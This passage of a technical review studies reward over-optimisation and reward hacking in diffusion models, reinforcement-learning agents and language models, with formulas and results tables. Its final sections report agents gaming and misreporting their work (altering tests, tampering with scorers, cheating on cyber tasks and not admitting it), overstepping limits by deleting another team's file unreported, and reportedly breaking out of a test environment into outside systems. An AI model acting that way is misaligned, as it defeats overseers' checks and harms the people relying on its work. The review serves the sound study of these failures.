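For each model, Black and colleagues chose by eye the last version before the images deteriorated. The usual safeguard is to penalise drift from the base model. This penalty preserved the match between text and image in *PRDP*'s own method, but its weight is hard to choose. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), the larger model SDXL gave good images at a weight of 10, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1.

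### Measuring an error that nobody set

One way to look for the hidden error is to score the images with a second reward model not used in training. When Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, the aesthetic score for the prompt "four wolves in the park" began to fall within 25,000 reward evaluations. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison a general test, called cross-reward generalization. They plot the second score against the training score, and treat it as a sign of over-optimisation if the second score falls, or rises only slowly, as the training score increases. In their tests, updating DDPO 100 times per round instead of twice raised the training reward faster but made over-optimisation worse.

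The test cannot detect errors that both scores share. PickScore and HPSv2, two widely used preference models, may share errors because both build on the same kind of image encoder, OpenCLIP-H. Suppose the training score is T + S + E and the second score is T + S + E′, where T is true quality, S is a shared error, and E and E′ are separate errors, all independent. By the covariance rule, weak steering raises true quality at a rate of Var(T), the second score at Var(T) + Var(S), and the training score at Var(T) + Var(S) + Var(E). If every variance is 1, the rates are 1, 2 and 3. Comparing the two scores reveals the gain due to E, but half of the second score's gain is still spurious because it comes from S.

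Gains in several scores are therefore hard to interpret. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) lists results for a model trained on PickScore alone, without a drift penalty. PickScore rose from 22.34 to 23.41, the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 6.15 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.24. The images may be better, or the three scoring models may all give higher scores to a certain look.

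Scoring images one at a time also misses a loss of variety. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) generate 64 images per prompt and measure their average pairwise distance with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. They also compute the Fréchet distance between these images and 64 from the base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One of their rewards is GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Fine-tuning that raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95 roughly halved the average DreamSim distance, from 0.302 to 0.155.

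Neither distance from the base model nor diversity is enough to judge quality. Correcting the base model's many GenEval failures requires moving away from it, so some distance is desirable. Irrelevant or broken images can raise diversity.

Human judgement comes closest to the real goal, but it is expensive, and a person who compares single images cannot notice that a generator keeps producing the same one. Small panels also leave much uncertainty. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) used 17 evaluators and describes the result as supporting evidence only.

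All these comparisons depend on how far training has gone, since hacking gets worse as optimisation continues. A method that has barely raised its reward will look harmless, so Passaro and colleagues evaluate each model when it first reaches a fixed reward. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares methods at the same aesthetic score, using 12 other measures.

### Group-relative training

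Since 2025, much of this work has used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method first developed for language models. For each prompt, the generator produces a group of images. An image's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes images with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Flow-matching models normally sample deterministically, so each starting noise leads to one image. Flow-GRPO adds random noise at each step to give the method alternatives to compare. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports that Flow-GRPO raised GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95% and the accuracy of text in images from 59% to 92%, and that more than 200 papers have followed.

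Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify the reward model's errors. Rewards of 0.900, 0.901 and 0.902 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as do rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If three images are almost equally good, the tiny differences between their scores may be mostly error, yet they affect training as much as large differences would. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *GARDO* that omitting the division helped only a little. After training on GenEval, the score from HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, was 6.91 without the division and 6.73 with it, compared with 9.70 for the base model.

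The kind of damage depends on the reward. Liu and colleagues describe a study that analysed two groups of rewards separately. Rewards for beauty or human preference led to over-stylised images, with oversaturated colours and extreme contrast. Rewards for matching the prompt led to deformed objects, such as letters distorted to score well on a text-recognition program. The study also proposes an extra reward model that detects such artefacts.

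Other experiments fit this division. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the aesthetic score, one method converged on a single painting style, while DDPO produced similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds even for the prompts "shark" and "fish". Rewarding legible text gave He and colleagues noisy images with blurred backgrounds, flaws that a text-recognition program isn't designed to penalise. A second preference score may miss over-stylisation if it favours the same styles as the first, but it is more likely to detect a deformed object.

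### Restraining only the suspicious images

A drift penalty on every image also slows down genuine improvement. GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, applies the penalty only where the reward looks unreliable. For each image x in a batch, it computes

U(x) = w(training reward) − average of w(other rewards),

where w is the share of the batch that the image beats on a given score. The other rewards are ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. An image that beats 95% of the batch on legible text but only 20% and 30% on the other two has U = 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. GARDO penalises drift only on the images with the highest values, roughly a tenth of the batch. It also multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which favours good images that differ from the rest.

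The table shows results after 2,000 training steps on GenEval. It leaves out ImageReward and the aesthetic score because GARDO uses both to select images, so they aren't independent checks.

| Generator | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no drift penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
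| GARDO without the diversity factor | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO matches the GenEval score of unpenalised training and avoids about 85% of the fall in HPSv3. It still ends slightly below the base model on both preference scores. The ordinary penalty gives the best preference scores, but at a much lower GenEval score, so its comparison with GARDO is not at equal reward.

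GARDO's selection rule can restrain a good image. For example, a legible sign on a plain wall may earn a high text score and a low aesthetic score without exploiting anything. The rule would also miss an exploit that scores highly on all three rewards.

GARDO also resets the reference point for measuring drift to the current model whenever drift passes a threshold. This allows continued improvement but removes any fixed limit on total drift. For bell curves of equal width, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between the means, so ten resets in the same direction add up to 100 times the threshold. In a longer run that rewarded legible text, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96 between 600 and 1,400 steps, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and GenEval from 0.65 to 0.60. These changes are small but in the direction expected from over-optimisation.

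The argument for letting a model move further from its base model is that the base model may be bad at the task. He et al. trained on prompts asking for one to nine objects, then tested on prompts asking for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time, GRPO with a strong penalty for moving away from the base model 9%, GRPO without the penalty 28%, and GARDO 38%.

### Training on real data alongside the reward

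Data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL) replaces the usual drift penalty, a reverse KL divergence, with the forward KL divergence, which is averaged over real data. As Liu and colleagues give it, the training loss is

reward loss + α·KL(p_data‖q),

where q is the generator's distribution. This divergence equals the NLL of the data plus a constant, so DDRL asks the generator to keep real images probable while it pursues the reward. In practice, as Passaro and colleagues explain, it adds a likelihood bound computed on real images or on samples from the base model.

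The ideal solution shows how this changes the result. For each image, setting the derivative of average reward + α × average log q(x) over the data to a constant μ, which keeps the total probability at one, gives

q(x) = α·p_data(x) / (μ − r(x)).

The usual penalty gives an exponential tilt instead. Take again two kinds of image with rewards of 1 and 0, equally common in the data and in the base model's output, with both penalties weighted 0.2. The usual penalty, which at this weight corresponds to λ = 5, leaves 0.7% of the samples in the unrewarded kind, while DDRL leaves 9%. At a weight of 0.05, the shares fall to about two in a billion and 2.4%. DDRL therefore preserves variety much better when the reward is strong.

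It protects less well against images that never occur in the data. Suppose every real image has a reward of 0 and an exploit absent from the data has a reward of 1. If the exploit makes up a share s of the samples, the objective is s + α·log(1 − s), which is highest at s = 1 − α. With α = 0.2, the exploit makes up 80% of the output. It disappears only when α is at least as large as its advantage in reward. Under the usual penalty with the same weight, an exploit with a probability of one in a million under the base model would make up only about 0.015% of the output.

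A real network cannot adjust each probability separately, so training on good images may also suppress bad ones. The evidence for this comes from tests of DDRL, which Liu and colleagues report used more than a million GPU hours and 10,000 human evaluations. They report that these tests showed data regularisation to be critical for preventing reward hacking. The survey does not give the scores, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from preserved variety and how much from fewer strange images.

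### Flattening the reward

Some methods fine-tune a generator by following the reward model's gradient back through the sampler. Kim and Sim compare the resulting exploits to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that greatly alter a classifier's output. They suspect that a reward is least reliable where it is steep, because a small change to the image then earns a large gain. They replace the reward r(x) with the lowest reward within a distance ρ of the image. One step against the gradient g approximates it:

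r(x − ρ·g/|g|) ≈ r(x) − ρ·|g|.

To first order, the method subtracts ρ times the reward's slope from the reward. Suppose a good image has a reward of 1 and a slope of 1, while an exploit has a reward of 1.5 and a slope of 100. With ρ = 0.01, the flattened rewards are 0.99 and 0.5, so the good image scores higher. Kim and Sim apply the same idea to the generator's weights and find that combining both changes generally works best. The reward model needs no retraining.

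The evidence comes from one generator tracked during fine-tuning on HPSv2. The steepness of the reward correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. But steepness and image quality may both simply change as training goes on, so a correlation within one run is weak evidence that steepness harms image quality.

The fine-tuning results are stronger. AlignProp, one of the gradient-based methods, raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's training reward from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered its PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With flattening, AlignProp reached a training reward of 32.02 and a PickScore of 21.53. Part of this gain must come from better optimisation, since the training reward rose so much. ReFL, a stronger method, reached 34.95 and 21.96 without flattening, and only 35.81 and 22.13 with it.

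Flattening had a less consistent effect on distance from the base model. It reduced the Fréchet distance from 76 to 49 for ReFL but increased it from 89 to 93 for another method, DRTune, although the training reward and PickScore rose in both cases. Flattening also cannot remove an error that extends over a wide region. If a reward model rates all saturated images slightly too highly, the slope is gentle, so the lowest score nearby is almost as wrong as the original.

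### How the signals compare with the physical cases

The training reward corresponds to the proxy residual. It improves if the optimisation works, whether or not it measures the right thing. Held-out scores correspond to the true residual, but they are weaker evidence because each has its own errors. If a model were steered by Darcy's law with the wrong source strength, a researcher could compute the residual from the correct equation and repeat the run using that equation. No such control run exists for human preference. An image experiment therefore cannot show how much of the harm comes from a wrong reward and how much the training method or an inexact sampler would cause even with a correct one.

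For narrow tasks, people can still check the truth directly, as they can by counting turtles.

Most of this work does not report held-out likelihood. Kim and Sim, He and colleagues, and Passaro and colleagues all compare their models without it. One reason is that the likelihood of a finished image has no simple formula in these models, so estimating it takes a lot of computation. Black and colleagues add that likelihood is a poor guide to visual quality. Some loss of likelihood may also be intended. A generated flow field should resemble the real ones, but people who fine-tune an image generator usually want images better than the average one in its training set.

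Likelihood would still help to detect lost variety, which scores for single images miss. One can approximate it with little extra work by comparing the ordinary denoising loss before and after fine-tuning on captioned images that the model has not seen. The likelihood rule for exact tilting suggests another easy check: score real images for the same prompts with the training reward. If the generated images score higher on average, the likelihood is already past its peak. Someone then has to look at the generated images to decide whether they are better or the generator has only learned to raise the reward.

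## Agents and language models trained on a stand-in reward

Two studies from 2022 defined the true reward themselves, so the error in a stand-in reward could be measured. The first specified a true reward and trained agents on faulty versions of it. The second used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate it.

### Rewards altered on purpose

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards for its actions. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing its next action from what it observes. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the video game Riverraid. They defined a true reward for each task and nine faulty proxies in all. They trained each agent only on a proxy, then scored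 it on the true reward.

| Kind of error | Example | Proxies | True reward fell as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Acceleration counts for too little | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | Average speed replaces commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed counts only near a merge | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases are too few to rank the three kinds of error. Even a proxy based on the wrong concept can be harmless. In Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, but one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, so they survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, and both rewards rose. However, a few agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it survived without playing.

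Besides network size, Pan and colleagues varied three aspects of an agent's ability. Longer training on a Riverraid proxy that penalised jerky movement too lightly first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, finer control of the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. More COVID testing gave the agent better information, but the true reward fell slightly, with no clear change in the proxy. In the last two cases, someone watching only the proxy would not have noticed the decline.

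### Why the true reward can drop suddenly

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Their clearest example is a highway where self-driving cars have to merge from a ramp. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, but large ones learned to stop on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down.

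An invented example shows why stopping gives a higher reward. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges at 20 metres per second and slows the others from 30 to 27, the average speed is 26.7. If it stops, the average is 28.6. If every car has to travel 3 km, the average trip takes 113 seconds with merging. Without merging, 20 cars finish in 100 seconds each while the other waits on the ramp. After it has waited a little over six minutes, the average commute is worse than with merging, and after half an hour it is 181 seconds. The average commute keeps rising for as long as the car waits, but its effect on the average speed is limited because it is only one of 21 cars and its speed cannot fall below zero.

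The change is probably abrupt because intermediate strategies score badly on the proxy. If the car merges at 10 metres per second and slows the highway traffic to 22, the average speed drops to 21.4. An agent therefore can't move gradually from merging to stopping while its proxy reward keeps improving. It has to switch, and the true reward drops when it does. Results from smaller networks would have given little warning of this drop. Pan and colleagues also saw the proxy reward jump at the threshold, which suggests that stopping was already the better strategy for the proxy before any agent could learn it.

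A correlation test also gives little warning. Most of the proxies tested had a strong positive correlation with the true reward across 30 runs of the same agent, even when that agent went on to exploit the proxy. By the covariance rule, such a correlation predicts only the effect of a small change in the agent's current behavior, so runs in which every car merges give no information about what happens when cars stop.

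The insulin case raises a different difficulty, because the true reward depends on which patient the experimenters have in mind. They chose the expected cost to a patient with little money, and the proxy was a medical measure of risk. Larger networks reduced the risk but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. An agent that gives ten extra units a day must prevent a visit roughly every 14 months to break even, and the larger networks did not prevent enough. A patient with good insurance might well prefer the proxy.

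### A large reward model in place of people

Language-model developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then raises the language model's score. Measuring the damage from errors in the reward model would take a huge number of extra human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

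They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its drift from the base model follows from a short calculation. Let u be the share of possible answers that a given answer beats. For a random answer, every u between 0 and 1 is equally likely, while the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = log n − (n−1)/n,

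which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. With d = √KL as the distance from the base model, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d).

R is the average gain in gold reward over the base model, in standard deviations. The coefficient α determines the early gain, and β determines how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own α and β. Setting the derivative of R to zero gives the peak for each method.

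| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

Suppose, only for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The peak is then at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers per question, and the gain is 1.25. A better proxy with β = 0.1 would double the gain at the peak, but reaching that peak would take about 200 billion answers per question. In practice, best-of-n with such a proxy would never reach over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning can go much further and is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 10 to d = 20 and raises the gain from 3.1 to 5.0.

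In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α hardly changed for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies therefore gave a higher peak at a greater distance. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size barely beat guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

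One question from the study was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth by definition, so it can't measure how far they depart from human judgement. Gao and colleagues name this as the study's main limitation.

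### Drift as a budget

In this study, the usual penalty on KL divergence from the base model worked like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, runs with and without the penalty had the same gold score, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from the base model, measured by KL, than best-of-n did for the same improvement. A model can drift in ways that affect neither the stand-in reward nor the gold score, so equal KL under two methods doesn't mean equal optimisation.

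The size of the language model made little difference: models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares this with the opposite result of Pan and colleagues, and with an experiment in direct alignment, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. In that experiment, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. The results may differ because the traffic agents were trained from scratch, so the size of the network determined which strategies they could learn, whereas a pretrained language model can already write almost any answer.

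### Light and heavy tails

Whether a limit on KL protects the true reward depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. Write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X the error. If the two are independent under the base model, the tilting factor splits:

exp(λU) = exp(λV)·exp(λX).

V then has exactly the distribution it would have if the reward were correct. The error does no harm to V and only uses up drift. If V and X both follow bell curves, the gain in true reward is

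Var(V)·√(2/(Var(V) + Var(X)))·d.

This is a straight line in d. With Var(V) = 1, its slope is 1.41 with no error and 1 if the error has the same variance as V. Independent noise of this kind can therefore explain a lower α but not a decline. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a related formula and attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

The picture changes if X has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a model can then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small drift while its true reward is no better than the base model's. The construction is simple. Change the model so that it produces an answer with an error above t once in every t answers. This raises the average proxy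 reward by at least about 1, and the drift is no more than

(1/t)·log(1/(t·P(X > t))).

For t = 1,000, this limit is about 500 nats if the errors follow a standard normal distribution and 0.99 nats if P(X > t) is e^(−t). If P(X > t) is 1/t², the limit is 0.007 nats and approaches zero as t grows. Since 999 answers in 1,000 are the same as before, the true reward hardly changes. For this last tail, the tilting constant Z is infinite for every λ above zero, so no tilted distribution exists.

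With light tails, a small drift allows only a small change in reward. If the error is also independent of V and V has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. They therefore examined the tails of real reward models. Scores from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, looked roughly like a bell curve on ordinary generated text. A search for strings with extremely high scores found little. Producing the best one in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by about 0.02, with a drift of 13 nats.

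This is reassuring about those models, but a light-tailed score suggests light-tailed errors without proving them, and the errors are probably not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has. They also point out that the disastrous models are only one family among many with high scores, so training might not find them. A reward with an upper limit rules out the disastrous models.

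*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* distinguishes three effects of selecting samples above an ever higher proxy score. Selection eventually harms the goal in the strong form, stops helping it in the weak form and keeps helping it in the benign form. When error and goal are independent, the outcome that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic is weak under this classification, because the average goal value returns to where it started and falls no further.

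Optimizing a proxy can do more harm when its error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the goal averages 1 and large errors occur mostly where the goal is small. If the probability of an error above m falls as 1/m², the samples with a proxy score above 100 have an average goal of about 0.0001. In this example, a lighter power-law tail makes the average goal fall faster as the proxy score rises, because an equally large error then requires an even smaller goal. The thickness of the tail therefore isn't enough to predict the harm.

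### Noise, ensembles and the amount of data

The gold-model design became a standard test bed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated it with open models and flipped a quarter of the labels, since human judges disagree about that often. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, then combined the scores either by taking the lowest or by subtracting a multiple of their variance from their mean. With best-of-n sampling, both rules eliminated over-optimisation up to n = 12,500. Reinforcement learning with the combined scores still needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single proxy needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

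An ensemble works when its members make different mistakes. If all five overrate long answers, even the lowest score is too high. It is encouraging that this ensemble succeeded although its members shared their training data and pretrained network. But the gold model used to measure that success was a related kind of network, and human judges might expose errors that all six models share.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much drift a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The gain in true reward is then at most

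σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given question. The first limit is the most that a drift of K can achieve with a perfect reward. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. The highest of m draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2·log m) on average. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 extra nats.

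The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The highest gold gain grew linearly with √(log M), which increases by only 40% over that range. The pattern held when a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the square root.

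The theory explains why gold scores rise and why they have a ceiling, but not why they fall. Its best proxy equals the average true reward given all the comparisons, and optimising that proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. The falling gold scores show that real proxies fall short of this ideal.

### A faulty reward that anyone can read

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a hand-written proxy reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Correctness did not affect the reward. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, and accuracy fell from 50% to 7%.

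After training, the share of the model's responses with a readable answer fell from 90% to 11%. The model could write at most 256 tokens (word fragments), but the reward favoured responses longer than that. Its responses grew to the limit, leaving no room for the answer line at the end. Of the 35 or so questions that the trained model did answer, it got 66% right, compared with 56% before training. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer or had run out of room. A test with a higher token limit would settle this.

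Their measure of true reward barely changed during the collapse. It gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The model began close to guessing, so its average score started at only about 0.10, and it ended at 0.03. On a chart, this looks like a flat line near zero, although accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Anyone who measures only a "true reward" has to check that it can register the failure. Training included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02, which did not prevent the collapse.

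### Agents that cheat on tasks

Many language models now learn from rewards that a program computes, such as a reward for code that passes its tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such checks are objective but narrow, and that an agent with access to files and tools can change the tests. The agent then alters the measurement, which goes further than choosing answers that a reward model overrates.

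Audits of finished agents show how large the gap can be between passing a task and solving it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports on 22 models that attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes relied on cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

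In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison that gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The table adds figures from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

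| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The enormous range of scores shows that more capable models don't inevitably cheat often. Small differences mean less, because each variant of a scenario ran five times and a gap of 0.3 percentage points would be fewer than two runs in 500. The scores also can't show why the models differ. Gray Swan tests finished products, whose developers chose different rewards, data and safeguards, so nobody can plot cheating against the amount of optimisation as Gao and colleagues did. A low rate on these scenarios doesn't rule out cheating elsewhere. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging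 Face's systems while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### How the comparison with physical generators works

The experiments on wrong rewards and wrong equations have the same basic plan. An experimenter knows the truth, optimises something else and watches both.

| | Physical generators | Agents with altered rewards | Language models with a gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
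| Truth | Correct equation and data that obey it | True reward function | Gold reward model |
| Proxy | Equation with a wrong shape or coefficient | Altered reward function | Smaller reward model |
| Size of the error | Deformation or error in the coefficient | Choice of altered reward | Size of the proxy and amount of data |
| Strength of optimisation | Weight λ | Network size, training, control, information | n, or length of training |
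| Evidence of failure | True residual, held-out likelihood, distance from the data | True reward | Gold score |
| Drift | Distance from the unsteered generator | Distance from a trusted policy | KL from the base model |

The true residual corresponds to the true reward or the gold score, and none of the three measures a loss of variety. Likelihood does not carry over in the same way. In the physical experiments, real data come from the distribution that the generator is meant to reproduce, so if steering makes held-out data less probable, the generator has got worse at its task. In preference training, the base model has learned from text or demonstrations that the developers want to improve on. The ideal result is something like the base model reweighted toward outputs with a higher true reward, and nobody has samples from that distribution.

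KL from the base model can't show whether a model was tilted towards the right reward. Suppose answers vary in quality and in length, independently and each with variance 1, and only quality matters. Tilting towards quality with λ = 1 raises the average quality by 1, while tilting towards length with the same λ leaves it unchanged, but the KL is 0.5 nats in both cases. Samples from the correct target would distinguish the two models. Their NLL would be 1 nat higher under the model that favours length than under the one that favours quality, and 0.5 nats higher than under the base model.

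Pan and colleagues found the same limit with agents. They measured how far each agent's actions were from those of a trusted agent and tested whether harmful agents were farther away than acceptable ones. With one measure of distance, the harmful agent was farther away 89% of the time on a highway bottleneck, but only 53% of the time in the merging example and 45% in the COVID simulation. Guessing would give 50%. Another measure scored 88% for COVID but only 57% for one of the traffic proxies. Such measures can miss harm because a small change in behaviour can have a large effect, as stopping one car on a ramp does for its passengers.

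The gold-model design could allow the missing likelihood test. Aouad and colleagues collected 8,192 answers to each test question and scored them with both the gold and proxy reward models. Weighting those answers by the gold reward would approximate samples from the correct target, at least for moderate weights. The experimenter could then calculate how probable the weighted answers are under a model tilted by the proxy reward. This would measure over-optimisation in language models in the same way as a wrong equation in a physical generator, though the gold model would still be a substitute for people.

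The starting points also differ. An unsteered physical generator already approximates its target, and if it were trained perfectly, the best weight for a wrong equation would be zero. A language model before preference training usually falls well short of what people want, so even a mediocre proxy helps at first. An early rise in the true reward is therefore weak evidence that the proxy is good.

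A wrong coefficient is the same error everywhere, so a few real fields may be enough to estimate the right one. A reward model's errors vary from answer to answer and tend to grow as optimisation moves away from its training data. New labels on those more distant answers can correct them. Gao and colleagues estimate that covering the same total distance d in k rounds, and retraining the proxy between rounds, adds β·d·log k to the gold gain. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, the gain would rise from 3.1 in one round to 7.3 in four. The estimate assumes that every new proxy is as good as the first and that the distances add up, and they tested neither assumption.
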